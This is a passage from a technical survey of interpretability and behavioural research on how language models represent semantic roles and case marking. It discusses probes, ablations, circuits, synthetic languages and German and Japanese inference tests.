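|---|---|---|---|
| man (+1) | man (+1) | 0 | same |
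| woman (−1) | woman (−1) | 0 | same |
| man (+1) | woman (−1) | +2 | reversed |
| woman (−1) | man (+1) | −2 | reversed |

*Why subtraction can hide a role that is perfectly readable in each sentence.*

A linear classifier turns each difference into a score and applies one cut-off. Here the "same" cases score in the middle, with "reversed" cases on both sides, so no single cut-off separates the two. The best cut-off gets three of the four cases right, or 75%.

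The limit applies however a model codes roles. A linear classifier in effect gives each sentence a score, g, and compares the difference between two scores with the cut-off. Call the two test constructions S and T, and suppose the sentence in construction S always comes first. Then

[g(S, man) − g(T, man)] + [g(S, woman) − g(T, woman)] = [g(S, man) − g(T, woman)] + [g(S, woman) − g(T, man)]

The left side adds the scores of the two pairs with the same roles, and the right side adds the scores of the two pairs with reversed roles. Because the sums are equal, both "same" pairs can't fall on one side of the cut-off while both "reversed" pairs fall on the other, so the classifier must get at least one of the four wrong. Putting two vectors side by side, as in the attention-head test, has the same limit. If the order within pairs is random, a linear classifier's expected accuracy is at most about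 75%.

The problem disappears if the order within each pair depends on the roles. If every "reversed" pair puts the man's sentence first, the −2 case never occurs, and a cut-off at +1 gets everything right. Neither version of the paper gives the order, but the researchers probably listed all the sentences with one giver before those with the other, which would have let a linear classifier work. GPT-2's 99.5% on one choice of constructions and the attention head's average of 79% are both above 75%, and neither a random order nor one fixed by construction could easily produce these scores.

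This objection probably doesn't explain the weak results, but it does make them hard to interpret, because the outcome depends on a procedural detail unrelated to language. A cleaner test would classify one sentence at a time by whether the man or the woman is the giver. Taking the absolute value of each difference would also help in the simple example, since the four cases would become 0, 0, 2 and 2.

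Denning and colleagues accept that models may store roles in a form a linear classifier can't read, but reply that linear classifiers have found many other things in language models, including sentiment, truth and places on a map. If these vectors do contain roles, they argue, the roles must be stored in a different format. This is a reasonable reply, but it concerns what a classifier can read from one sentence. A linear classifier can fail to tell whether two sentences match on a property even when it can read that property perfectly from each sentence alone.

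Roles also differ from sentiment because a role belongs to one noun in the sentence, while a whole sentence can be more or less positive. To record who acted, a vector has to link the agent role to a particular noun, and this has to work across different nouns, such as "lawyer", "chef" and "tiger".

The choice of models also limits the conclusion. All four date from 2023 or earlier, and the largest has 8 billion weights. Denning and colleagues used models trained only on word prediction, to test whether that alone produces human-like representations of roles. Larger models did no better in their tests, but the range of sizes was narrow. When a model answers a question about a sentence, it can also draw on the vectors of all the sentence's words, so it doesn't need to store the roles in the full stop's vector.

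### What newer models keep at the full stop

Linking a noun to its part in a sentence is known as the binding problem. If a model simply added its vectors for "dog", "bit" and "man", the sum would be the same whoever did the biting. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test whether models solve it with a scheme that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990:

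sentence vector ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f stands for a word and each r for a position, such as subject or object. The paper calls these positions "roles", but they are not semantic roles. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which produces a grid. W and b turn the sum of the grids into a vector of the right size.

An example shows why this distinguishes the two events. Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" (0, 1), and let "subject" be (1, 0) and "object" (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "The dog bit the man" becomes a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "The man bit the dog" has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding only the word vectors would give (1, 1) for both sentences.

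McCoy and colleagues studied seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They took the vector at the full stop after sentences like "The spy helped the poet" and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. Any of the 80 occupations could be the subject or the object, so word meaning gave little help in telling which was which. The decoder reconstructed every sentence correctly, for every model and at all five depths tested. It did the same when the researchers replaced the model's vector with one computed from the equation.

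Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used a simpler method. They trained linear probes on the last-layer vector at the full stop, using sentences like "The actor will see the chef". The probes identified the subject and the object with high accuracy in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

So the model's representation of the full stop can contain all the information needed to work out who did what in a simple sentence. But these sentences are all active and follow the same pattern, so the second word is always both the subject and the agent, and a probe can succeed by identifying which word came second.

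McCoy and colleagues' results on harder sentences, some passive or with several clauses, suggest that these vectors mostly record word position. The decoders usually reproduced more than half of these sentences word for word. A version of the equation that numbered words from both ends of the sentence matched the models' vectors much better than one based on grammatical structure.

This fits Denning and colleagues' results. Word positions and the word "by" are enough to identify the agent of a passive, but doing so still requires applying the grammar. A simple classifier can read one position in a fixed pattern, but it can't use the same direction in the vector to identify the giver across 12 constructions unless the model has already applied the grammar.

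When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS a task that required grammar, such as turning an active sentence into a passive, they modelled the vectors of all the words in the sentence, not just the full stop. Describing each word by a position such as "noun of the subject" or "adjective of the object" matched the vectors better than counting words did. Moving a word to a new position in the sentence's structure worked much better when they edited the vectors of other words as well as its own. Information about structure thus seems to be spread over several words, so a test that reads a single vector will miss part of it.

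### A Greek test that holds the roles constant

In Greek, as in German, case lets speakers change the word order without changing who does what. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) used this to study how the representation of word order changes between layers. They tested three related Greek models on sentences meaning "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". In the relative clause, half of the sentences put the subject first ("the student likes") and half put the verb first ("likes the student"). In both orders, the nominative article on "student" shows that the student likes the teacher.

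The main experiment used 128 sentences. For each layer, the researchers reduced the activations after the Greek word for "that" to their mean, their variance and two measures of the shape of their distribution. They then trained a linear probe on these four values to tell subject-first from verb-first clauses. The probe did best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones.

The main result comes from training a probe on layers 20 to 31 and testing it on the earlier layers. In the early layers where this transfer failed most clearly, the probe labelled almost every clause as subject-first, including 99.3% of verb-first clauses and 98.0% of subject-first ones, so it was right only 49.3% of the time. The 99.3% figure therefore doesn't show that the late layers had converted every clause to the usual order. If the typical size of the four numbers changes between layers, nearly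 all the early values could fall on one side of a cut-off learned from the late ones. The researchers did rescale the numbers, but this would prevent the problem only if they rescaled each layer separately.

Other results give better support for a real change of format. One measure ignores the cut-off and checks only whether the probe ranks subject-first clauses above verb-first ones. On this measure, the late probe scored significantly below chance in the early layers, so it tended to rank the clauses the wrong way round. When the researchers trained a separate probe on each layer, the weights changed sign around layer 22. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that the late layers recode word order towards the subject-first form. The layers probably do change how they code order, but the direction of the change is less certain, especially since the late layers contain little readable information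 about order.

None of this measures whether the models track who likes whom. The roles are the same in both versions of every sentence, so a model that reversed them could produce the same results. The verbs, which include "like", "hate", "know" and "admire", also don't describe actions, so strictly speaking the sentences have no agent.

A test of roles would keep the word order fixed and change the case, which is easy to do in Greek. "O daskalos pou sympathei **i** mathitria" means "the teacher whom the student likes", and "O daskalos pou sympathei **ti** mathitria" means "the teacher who likes the student". The verb comes first in both clauses, and only the student's article shows who likes whom. A probe that could distinguish these clauses, for nouns and verbs it had not seen in training, would be detecting something much closer to a role.

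### Present, prominent and used

Many claims that a model does or doesn't "represent" roles confuse three properties. Information is *present* if some procedure can extract it from the activations. It is *prominent* if it accounts for much of the difference between sentence vectors. It is *used* if changing it changes what the model writes. Only comprehension tests can show whether the model also gives the right answer.

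The presence of role information is the easiest to demonstrate and can mean the least. The printed sentence "The dog was bitten by the man" contains all the information needed to identify the biter, but printing it does not assign any roles. McCoy and colleagues' decoder is a six-layer transformer, powerful enough to do much of the processing itself. A simple probe that gives the right answer for new words, in constructions it was not trained on, is much better evidence that the model has worked out the roles. BERT's attention head did well by that standard, but the full vectors in Denning and colleagues' experiment did not.

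Similarity scores measure how prominent a feature is in a model's activations, and so do most plots of those activations. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) plots the final-layer vectors of small models. Agents form a partly separate cluster, while other roles largely overlap. But in the largest of these models, the two main dimensions account for only 7.3% of the variation, so roles that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may still be easy to separate in the full vectors.

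To test whether a model uses information, researchers either remove something, as in ablation experiments, or edit the activations. McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS's vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" while the model was putting sentences into the present tense. They subtracted the equation's term for "polite" describing the object and added the term for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer as if the economists had been polite. Such edits worked 98% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model uses grammatical structure, but the edits only changed who was polite and left who stopped whom unchanged.

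Zhang and McCoy come closer to testing roles. They gave models prompts like "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and replaced some of the activations with those from a matching prompt about a linguist. At the right layers and words, this shifted the model's prediction from "actor" towards "linguist". But completing the passive sentence doesn't necessarily require knowing who did the seeing, because it already mentions the student and a model could simply name the only other person. That shortcut would fail with three people. After "The linguist will see the student, and the student will see the chef. The student will be seen by the", the linguist and the chef are both possible answers, and only their roles determine which is right.

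## Training and ablation experiments: how role knowledge arises

Probes can find role information in a model, but they don't show whether the model needs it or how the model acquired it. In ablation experiments, researchers test whether the information is needed. They disable part of a trained model, often by setting some of its weights to zero, and check whether it can still do the task. In training experiments, they study how the information is acquired. They train otherwise identical models on texts that differ in a known way, such as whether nouns have case endings, and compare what the models learn.

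Both designs have pitfalls. If a model has a backup mechanism, disabling a part it normally uses may have no visible effect. Disabling a part may also damage the model in general, so a good ablation experiment includes a comparison in which researchers disable the same number of randomly chosen parts. Training experiments require many models, so the models are small.

### Disabling the neurons that respond to agents

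*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* combines the two designs. The researchers trained four transformers on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The models had between 0.4 million and 57 million weights, not counting the word vectors. Each model then received a question and a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" and "The dog took a long walk in the park", and had to pick out the words that answered the question. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how well the chosen words overlap with the right ones.

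| | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained, layers frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Pretrained, all weights trained on the questions | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

*F1 scores by model size. In the first two rows, only the word vectors and a simple answering component learned from the questions.*

Pretraining on Wikipedia added 12 to 19 points, even though the layers were frozen during training on the questions. The word vectors were still trained, which seems to account for much of the gain. When the researchers also froze the word vectors, except the one for the token that separates the question from the sentence, pretraining added only 3.6 points in the largest model and 2.7 in the next largest, with no reliable gain in the other two. The scores also combine reversible sentences with the rest, so a model could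 get some of these points by matching "who" with a person.

Each transformer layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block of hundreds or thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number from a word's vector. For the ablation experiment, the researchers selected up to 20 neurons per layer whose activity best separated agents from other roles. They set those neurons' weights to zero in the pretrained model, trained it on the questions, and scored it on the questions whose answer was an agent.

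| Model size | Before ablation | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4M | 2.9 | 0.0 | −2.9 |
| 3.2M | 13.4 | 11.5 | −1.9 |
| 18.9M | 12.5 | 14.4 | +1.9 |
| 56.7M | 9.6 | 24.0 | +14.4 |

*F1 on questions about agents, with and without the agent neurons.*

The researchers conclude that small models need their agent neurons to find the agent, but that these neurons interfere with the task in larger models. The evidence for interference is weak. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the largest model could barely do the task before the ablation. It scored 9.6 on agents and 5.4 overall, while a model of the same size reached 65.8 in the main experiment. Disabling its neurons for manner (how someone did something) raised its overall score to 10.0, nearly as much as disabling its agent neurons did (to 11.2). Because disabling either set raised the score, the gain looks more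 like variation between runs than interference from agent neurons.

The researchers also tested GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. These results are more reliable because they come from five runs each and include a comparison with random neurons. Disabling agent neurons had less effect in larger models, but the effect did not reverse. It lowered the agent score by 9.4 points in the 124-million-weight GPT-2 but only 0.8 in the 355-million-weight version. In Pythia, the score fell by 8.3 points at 70 million weights and 1.5 at 160 million, and the 0.5-point rise at 410 million was indistinguishable from zero. Disabling random neurons changed the score by at most 0.4 points.

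The effect may fade in larger models because they spread information about agents over more neurons or have backups for those neurons. It could also fade because of the limit of 20 neurons per layer, which is 4% of a layer in the smallest Wikipedia model but less than 1% in the largest. Another test disabled whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time. It took 2.3 of the smallest model's 4 layers to account for 80% of the total effect on agents, and 21.3 of the 48 in the larger GPT-2. The researchers take this increase as a sign that larger models distribute the processing more widely. But the share of layers falls from 58% to 44%, so the effect is slightly more concentrated in the larger model relative to its size.

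### Circuits for instruments, places and times

Instead of looking for single neurons, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out a task. They used pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in a small word or phrase:

- "The courier delivered the package to the" should continue with a destination, such as "office".
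- "The courier delivered the package with the" should continue with an instrument, such as "truck".

They kept the sentence pairs that a model completed correctly. For each connection between two components (attention heads or feed-forward blocks), they measured how much the signal differed between the two sentences and multiplied this by an estimate of how strongly the signal affects the probability of the right word. The 200 connections with the largest scores formed the circuit. This approximation is faster than disabling thousands of connections one by one.

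In the fully trained one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the circuits contained 31 to 36 components, and the 20 most important held 90% to 92% of the total score. These percentages appear to be shares of the selected circuit's score, not the whole model's, which makes the score look more concentrated than it is. In a circuit of 34 equally important components, any 20 would hold 59% of the score.

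The circuits for different roles had little in common, and they took shape at different times. The circuit for instruments settled into a stable set of components by training step 128 of 143,000, the one for times by step 5,000, and the one for beneficiaries (the people an action is for) by step 50,000. After that, the researchers found only gradual changes.

In their figures, the model depended on its instrument circuit by step 32 and its time circuit by step 512, in both cases before the circuit had settled. These figures don't support their claim that circuits settle before the model comes to depend on them. The early dates are also doubtful, because the measure of dependence divides by the difference in accuracy between the full model and one with its connections disabled, and this difference is probably tiny after 32 steps. The same Pythia model hadn't even learned to choose between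 "is" and "are" by step 512.

Aljaafari and colleagues tested whether circuits carry over between models by comparing each model's 30 most important components. They measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either list. The overlap was 0.24 between the smallest Pythia and the 410-million-parameter Pythia, 0.42 between the 410-million- and billion-parameter Pythias, and 0.51 between the largest Pythia and a Llama model of similar size. An overlap of 0.51 means that about 20 of the 30 components matched. The connections between components overlapped much less, at 0.11 to 0.17.

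Matching attention heads across models by number is questionable because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. If two models were trained from different random starting points, the third head in a layer of one may not have the same function as the third head in that layer of the other. Feed-forward blocks are easier to match because each layer has only one, and they may account for much of the overlap.

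These circuits also provide little evidence about whether models track who did what to whom. The study covered eight roles (beneficiary, instrument, destination, source, path, location, time and topic), but not agent or patient. In the courier example, "to" or "with" largely determines what kind of word should come next, so a model can succeed without distinguishing between two participants. The BERT attention head that distinguished givers from receivers is more direct evidence on that question.

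### Agreement: stable behaviour, changing machinery

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject-verb agreement, which is a cue to roles. They tested the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter version on sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A model passed an item only if it favoured "is" after the first and "are" after the second.

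They tested a group of neurons in two ways. Let G be the model's preference for the right verb, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities. The first test replaces the group's activity with its average over many sentences. The second replaces it with its activity in the matching sentence, where the subject has the other number:

necessity = (G − G after averaging) / G

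sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G in the matching sentence)

Suppose the preference for "is" over "are" is 3 after "The key to the cabinet" and −3 after "The keys to the cabinet". If replacing a group of neurons' activity with its average reduces the 3 to 0.6, the group is 80% necessary. If replacing it with the activity from the other sentence turns the 3 into −1.5, the group is 75% sufficient, because the preference has moved 4.5 of the 6 points towards "are".

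The billion-weight model got 99.0% of the pairs right by step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, and 94.8% at the end. Meanwhile, the circuit kept changing. Two attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb early on, but a different head did so later. The circuit generally got smaller, but not steadily. It needed 42 neurons to pass 50% on both measures at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. By the end of training, Yao and colleagues could capture the main route with 18 neurons and a single head, and the same circuit worked on natural sentences from Wikipedia.

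Models can therefore learn a grammatical cue early and process it with very few components. The finding also limits what we can conclude from a circuit in a finished model, since a different circuit may have produced the same behaviour earlier in training. A model that passes this test has identified the subject, which isn't always the agent.

### Adding case to English

Comparing models of two real languages, such as English and Russian, can't show what case contributes, because the languages differ in too many other ways. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, avoided this problem by altering English. They took about 35,000 grammatically annotated newspaper sentences and rewrote them by rule. In one version, singular subjects ended in "-kar", plural subjects in "-kon", singular objects in "-kin" and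 plural objects in "-ker". They also made versions with each of the six possible orders of subject, verb and object, and one with the order chosen at random for each sentence.

The researchers then hid one verb per example and trained a network to predict whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural. The network was an LSTM, a type common before transformers, and it could read the words on both sides of the gap. To make the prediction, it had to identify which noun was the missing verb's subject.

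| Endings on nouns | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| No added endings | 88.6% | 74.1% |
| Show number only | 96.0% | 86.1% |
| Show role and number, but singular subjects and plural objects look alike | 99.3% | 93.6% |
| Show role and number without ambiguity | 99.2% | 98.7% |

*Accuracy when word order is flexible, from Ravfogel and colleagues.*

Flexible word order is the most informative condition because order gives no help. Without case marking, a reader could not tell who saw whom in some of its sentences, such as a rearranged "the lawyer saw the doctor". Unambiguous case marking solved the problem almost completely. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same with two fixed orders, object-verb-subject and verb-object-subject, where accuracy with unambiguous case was also above 98% for both subjects and objects.

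Endings that show only number, and so don't distinguish subjects from objects, produced about 70% of the improvement for subjects and half of the improvement for objects. They help because only the main noun of each subject or object carries one, so the network can use them to identify the main nouns. The rest of the improvement came from endings that distinguish roles. The third row of the table roughly parallels German, in which some forms identify a noun's case and others don't. Ambiguous endings lowered accuracy for objects, but the network still did much better than with no case at all.

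In a further experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues tested which rule a network would learn when its training data fit two rules equally well. They used subject-object-verb order but removed every sentence with an object from training, so the subject was always both the first main noun of the clause and the noun nearest before the verb. On new sentences with objects, accuracy was 93% when the subject and object had the same grammatical number and 60% when they differed. They conclude that the network learned the "nearest noun" rule. But a network that always followed that rule would have scored close to 0% when the numbers differed, so the result suggests a mixture of the two rules. It does show that this kind of network had no strong built-in preference for the first noun. A model that relies on the first-noun heuristic in English may therefore have learned it from English text.

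The experiment tested case marking under favourable conditions. The researchers trained the network on the same question they later tested it on, with the right answers supplied, and the case endings were perfectly regular. Language models aren't given those answers in pretraining.

### Marking only the unusual participants

Many languages mark case on only some arguments, a pattern linguists call differential argument marking. *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2025) gives a Spanish example. The object has no marker in "Pepe ve la película" ("Pepe sees the film"), but it takes "a" in "Pepe ve a la actriz" ("Pepe sees the actress"), because people are unusual as grammatical objects and a listener might otherwise expect the actress to be the one acting.

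Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, tested which systems of this kind a language model learns easily. They invented 18 rules and applied each to the same collection of English film subtitles, which contained about 184 million tokens. One rule added a marker, "P", after every animate object, so "The doctor helped the boy P" and the unmarked "I read the book" were both correct. They trained a separate small GPT-2 on each version of the subtitles and tested whether it gave a correct sentence a higher probability per token than the same sentence with the marker wrongly added or removed.

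Among the rules that depended on one noun, models did better when the marker fell on unusual participants, such as animate objects or inanimate subjects (85%), than when it fell on the usual ones (68%). Human languages also tend to mark unusual participants. They selectively mark objects far more often than subjects, but the models scored only slightly higher on object rules (79%) than on subject rules (74%). Rules that required comparing the subject with the object were hardest, at 59%. In a separate test, every model nearly always preferred the marker in its correct position, so confusion about where to place it doesn't explain the errors.

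The preference for marking unusual participants may have other causes. Rules that mark them affected 7% to 35% of the relevant clauses, while the opposite rules affected 65% to 93%, so models saw the marker less often when it marked unusual participants. Deng and colleagues find that frequency can't explain all of the difference, but they couldn't vary frequency independently and trained only one model per rule. They also note that English already tends to add endings to less usual forms, such as plurals.

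Lian and colleagues tested whether networks that learn a language with haphazard case marking will make the marking systematic. They trained pairs of very small networks on a miniature language in which either the agent or the patient could come first and the case marker was optional. The networks began to use the marker selectively only after they had to communicate, with one describing an event and the other working out who did what to whom. This fits with Deng and colleagues' results, because a learner can find an existing system easy to learn without ever inventing it. It also suggests that models trained only to predict text might not share every human tendency, because their training doesn't test whether a listener understands them.

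Deng and colleagues kept English word order, so the first noun was always the subject and their models never needed the case marker to identify the agent. The models learned when to expect a marker, which is different from using one to work out who acted.

### Crossing word order with case

Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, built 96 artificial grammars that combined three word orders with two case systems and several other features. The ending "-ca" marked the patient in the accusative system, as in "I eats appleca", and the agent in the ergative system. They extracted the content of English sentences and used a computer grammar to express it in each artificial language, producing about 4.1 million sentences per language. They then trained three small GPT-2 models on each language and tested them on 34 points of grammar.

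| Word order | Accusative | Ergative | Languages in the sample (accusative / ergative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb-object | 94.1% | 89.3% | 9 / 1 |
| Subject-object-verb | 87.0% | 84.6% | 29 / 16 |
| Verb-object-subject | 86.2% | 89.0% | 1 / 2 |

*Average accuracy over all 34 points of grammar, and the number of human languages with each combination.*

For each order, the models did better with the case system that is more common among human languages with that order. For verb-object-subject order, though, three languages are too few to establish a tendency. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest that a case system is easier when sentences with and without an object start alike. With subject-verb-object order and accusative case, "Mary sleeps" and "Mary eats appleca" both begin with an unmarked noun and a verb. Ergative case would put an ending on "Mary" in the second sentence only.

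The models departed from human languages in more complex constructions. Some languages use a special verb form in embedded clauses, and some treat phrases like "John's destruction of the city" as ordinary noun phrases. No language in the researchers' sample does both, but the models learned this combination best of all those tested on such phrases (89.7%). This may be partly because the content came from English, which uses this kind of noun phrase.

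In plain clauses with two participants, the models chose the correct case form 96.6% of the time for agents and 97.9% for patients. They also scored 100% on word order. But each grammar had only one clause order, so case and order always indicated the same agent. Neither the training sentences nor the tests required a model to follow case when it conflicted with word order.

### What follows for real languages

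Ravfogel and colleagues' flexible-order condition shows that neural networks can use case to find the subject when the data mark it consistently. Small transformers can also learn from raw text which forms case requires. Nothing about these networks seems to prevent them from learning case as a cue, so if models misread real German or Turkish sentences in which case is clear, something else has to explain it.

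Real text differs from these artificial languages in ways that might matter. German case marking is often ambiguous and seldom needed to identify the agent, so a model gains little from relying on it, and many models train mostly on English. None of the experiments above combines all the steps of a direct test: training language models on raw text with case marking and flexible word order, varying how often case is needed to identify the agent, and then testing whether the models can tell who acted in reversible sentences.

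### The reversal curse is a different problem

Another well-known failure is the "reversal curse", described by Lukas Berglund and others in 2023, in which a model that has learned a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, reproduced it by training small models on invented families. After learning "A is the father of B", the models were much better at completing the fact from A than at answering "Who is the father of B?" The gap was just as large for relations such as friendship, which mean the same in both directions, so the main cause can't be that the models don't know how "father" relates to "son". It nearly vanished for facts about people's jobs, which the training text had stated in both orders. The curse is mainly a problem of recall, because the model has to retrieve the missing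 name from its weights and the question is a poor cue for it. When a model reads "The dog was bitten by the man", both participants are in the text and it only has to decide which one acted. The two problems can still overlap, since Zhu and colleagues' models also seem to have done worse in the reverse order when the prompt itself stated the fact. But a model that can't recall A from B hasn't necessarily confused the father with the son, so the reversal curse isn't evidence that models misassign roles in the sentences they read.

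## Comprehension tests in languages that mark roles with case

Small networks can learn to find the subject from case endings if their training text uses the endings consistently. Comprehension tests can show whether models trained on ordinary text do the same in real languages. Languages with case allow a cleaner test than English.

To put the patient first in English, a tester has to change the construction, and a model might rely on the "by" of a passive without analysing the rest of the sentence. In German, a tester can reorder two phrases without changing the words, which preserves the meaning, or keep the nouns in place and change their case, which reverses the roles. Word order and meaning can therefore vary independently, and a model that infers roles from word order will make predictable errors.

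### One item from a German inference test

Reinig and Markert built their test set, WOGLI (Word Order in German Language Inference), on this principle. Each of its 16,971 items pairs a sentence such as "Der Arzt warnt den Kunden" ("The doctor warns the client") with two others, and the model has to decide whether each follows from the first. One of the two swaps the roles but keeps the subject first, while the other keeps the roles but puts the object first. All the participants are people, so a model can't use animacy to identify the roles. The researchers left out ambiguous combinations, such as two feminine singular nouns. A separate set contains sentences that both swap the roles and put the object first.

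| Second sentence | Meaning | Does it follow? | Word-overlap shortcut | First-noun heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Der Kunde warnt den Arzt | The client warns the doctor | no | yes (wrong) | no |
| Den Kunden warnt der Arzt | The doctor warns the client | yes | yes | no (wrong) |
| Den Arzt warnt der Kunde | The client warns the doctor | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |

*What two shortcuts predict after "Der Arzt warnt den Kunden" (the doctor warns the client). Only the first two rows belong to the main test.*

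A model that relies on word overlap accepts any sentence with the same words as the original, even if some endings differ. A model that relies on the first noun treats the doctor as the agent of the original and accepts only sentences that also start with the doctor. Both shortcuts score 50% on the main test but make opposite errors.

### Saying yes to almost everything

The newest model in this test dates from 2021, and the largest has 1.2 billion weights. The first three in the table below learned the inference task from the machine-translated German examples in which the object almost never comes first. They scored between 75% and 85% on ordinary German examples of the task.

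| Model | Roles swapped, subject first | Roles kept, object first | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT (base) | 0.3% | 100% | 50.2% |
| Multilingual BERT (base) | 0.0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| GBERT-large | 27.4% | 87.9% | 57.7% |
| XLM-R (large) | 46.2% | 64.6% | 55.4% |
| mT5-large | 68.7% | 35.8% | 52.3% |

*Accuracy on WOGLI, from Reinig and Markert. The last two rows come from single runs.*

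The two base models accepted almost every sentence. Word overlap can explain their answers, but the first-noun heuristic can't, because it would have produced the reverse pattern, with perfect scores in the first column and zero in the second. mT5-large's scores lean towards that pattern, but it rejected most sentences of both kinds, so a bias towards "no" could also explain them.

The third kind of sentence shows that word order still had some influence on GBERT-large. The model accepted 73% of the sentences like "Der Kunde warnt den Arzt", 88% of those like "Den Kunden warnt der Arzt" and 99.9% of those like "Den Arzt warnt der Kunde". If only the shared words mattered, these rates should have been equal. The first and last kinds mean the same thing, but the model accepted the one that names the doctor first much more often. It may have been using the first-noun heuristic, or matching the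 nouns of the two sentences position by position. Either way, the effect was modest compared with the model's strong overall tendency to accept the sentences.

Case had a small effect too. The first two sentences both name the client first but differ in case, and GBERT-large accepted the correct one 15 points more often. Reinig and Markert also found that the model rejected 37% of the role-swapped sentences when both nouns were singular and 24% when one was plural. They conclude that the change in the verb's ending did not help the model much. All the singular pairs also include a masculine noun, whose article changes with case, while only 4 of the 12 singular-plural patterns include a masculine singular noun. The gap may therefore mean that case helped the model more than agreement did.

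### Did the models lack the grammar or ignore it?

An earlier German test suggests that at least one of these models was more capable than its WOGLI score implies. *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (Zaczynska, Feldhus and colleagues, 2020) compared how well models predicted correct and incorrect sentences. One set of 348 sentences put the object first, as in "Diese Romane empfahl der Autor" ("The author recommended these novels"). The incorrect version has the plural verb "empfahlen", which agrees with the novels. The better of the two models preferred the correct verb 80% of the time and the other 73%, compared with 94% and 97% on simple sentences without an object.

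The model that scored 80% is the same German BERT that accepted everything in WOGLI. It could often find the subject of an object-first clause when the test only required it to prefer the right verb, so its failure on WOGLI is probably due largely to the translated inference examples, which rewarded matching words. The comparison is loose, though, because the agreement test used objects such as novels, which can't recommend anything, so animacy may have helped the model identify the subject.

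Rochereau, Sagot and Dupoux (2019), in *Neural language modeling of free word order argument structure*, tested case and word order more thoroughly. They took 50 sentences, such as one about a soldier writing an officer a letter, and put the three nouns in all six orders. They also swapped the nouns' roles, and made ungrammatical versions by giving two nouns the same case. They measured how often a model rates a random grammatical version above a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is chance. German BERT scored 0.82 on average and at least 0.78 in every order. An older LSTM network scored 0.57 and tended to rate sentences with two nominatives above correct ones.

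People scored only 0.63, but this is weak evidence that BERT handles German better than they do, because many of the "grammatical" versions have the letter doing the writing. People rated these as unnatural even though they were instructed to disregard how likely the event was. BERT's result is good evidence that it could recognise a complete set of cases in any order, but not that it tracked who wrote to whom, because "the soldier writes the officer a letter" and "the officer writes the soldier a letter" both count as grammatical.

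### What extra training changed

Reinig and Markert also added WOGLI items to the translated training set of about 392,000 examples. GBERT-large reached 86% on the rest of WOGLI with 102 added items, though its score varied between runs, and 99.98% with 1,037. Its accuracy on ordinary inference examples stayed the same. It also generalized to sentences with pronoun subjects (98.9%), with objects in the dative case (94.7%) and with verbs like "give" (99.6%).

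The third kind of sentence, such as "Den Arzt warnt der Kunde", was the exception. The model trained on 1,037 extra items averaged only 23% on these, with large differences between runs. In all the added examples, object-first sentences followed from the original and subject-first ones didn't. A model could therefore learn to predict that a sentence follows whenever its object comes first. That rule requires recognising the object from case or agreement, but not working out who warned whom.

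GBERT-large was already getting nearly all of these sentences wrong before the extra training, so the new examples didn't cause the problem. They raised the main score to almost 100%, but most of these errors remained. If a model has trained on examples built like the test, a high score is weak evidence that it tracks roles until it has also been tested on the missing combination of word order and roles.

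### Swapping particles in Japanese

Japanese allows a similar test with less ambiguous marking. Separate particles after the nouns mark the subject ("ga") and the object ("o"). Yanaka and Mineshima (2022), in *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity*, took inference examples such as "The little girl is looking at the woman" and changed them in two ways. One change moves the phrases together with their particles, which keeps the meaning. The other leaves the nouns in place and swaps the particles, so the sentence now means that the woman is looking at the girl.

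The study tested seven Japanese and multilingual BERT-type models. When the particles were swapped, the models gave the same answer in 92% to 99% of cases. People did so in 67% of cases, but kept 93% of their answers when only the word order changed. Many answers should stay the same after a swap, because in most of the pairs neither sentence followed from the other to begin with. The pairs in which the second sentence did follow from the original are a better test, because swapping "ga" and "o" should usually change the answer. The models still kept 88% to 99% of their answers on these pairs.

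This looks like the German result, since the models were mostly comparing words. But the test sentences are less natural than WOGLI's. People judged only 23% of the pairs with swapped particles to be natural, because swapping the particles can produce an implausible sentence, such as one in which a guitar plays a man.

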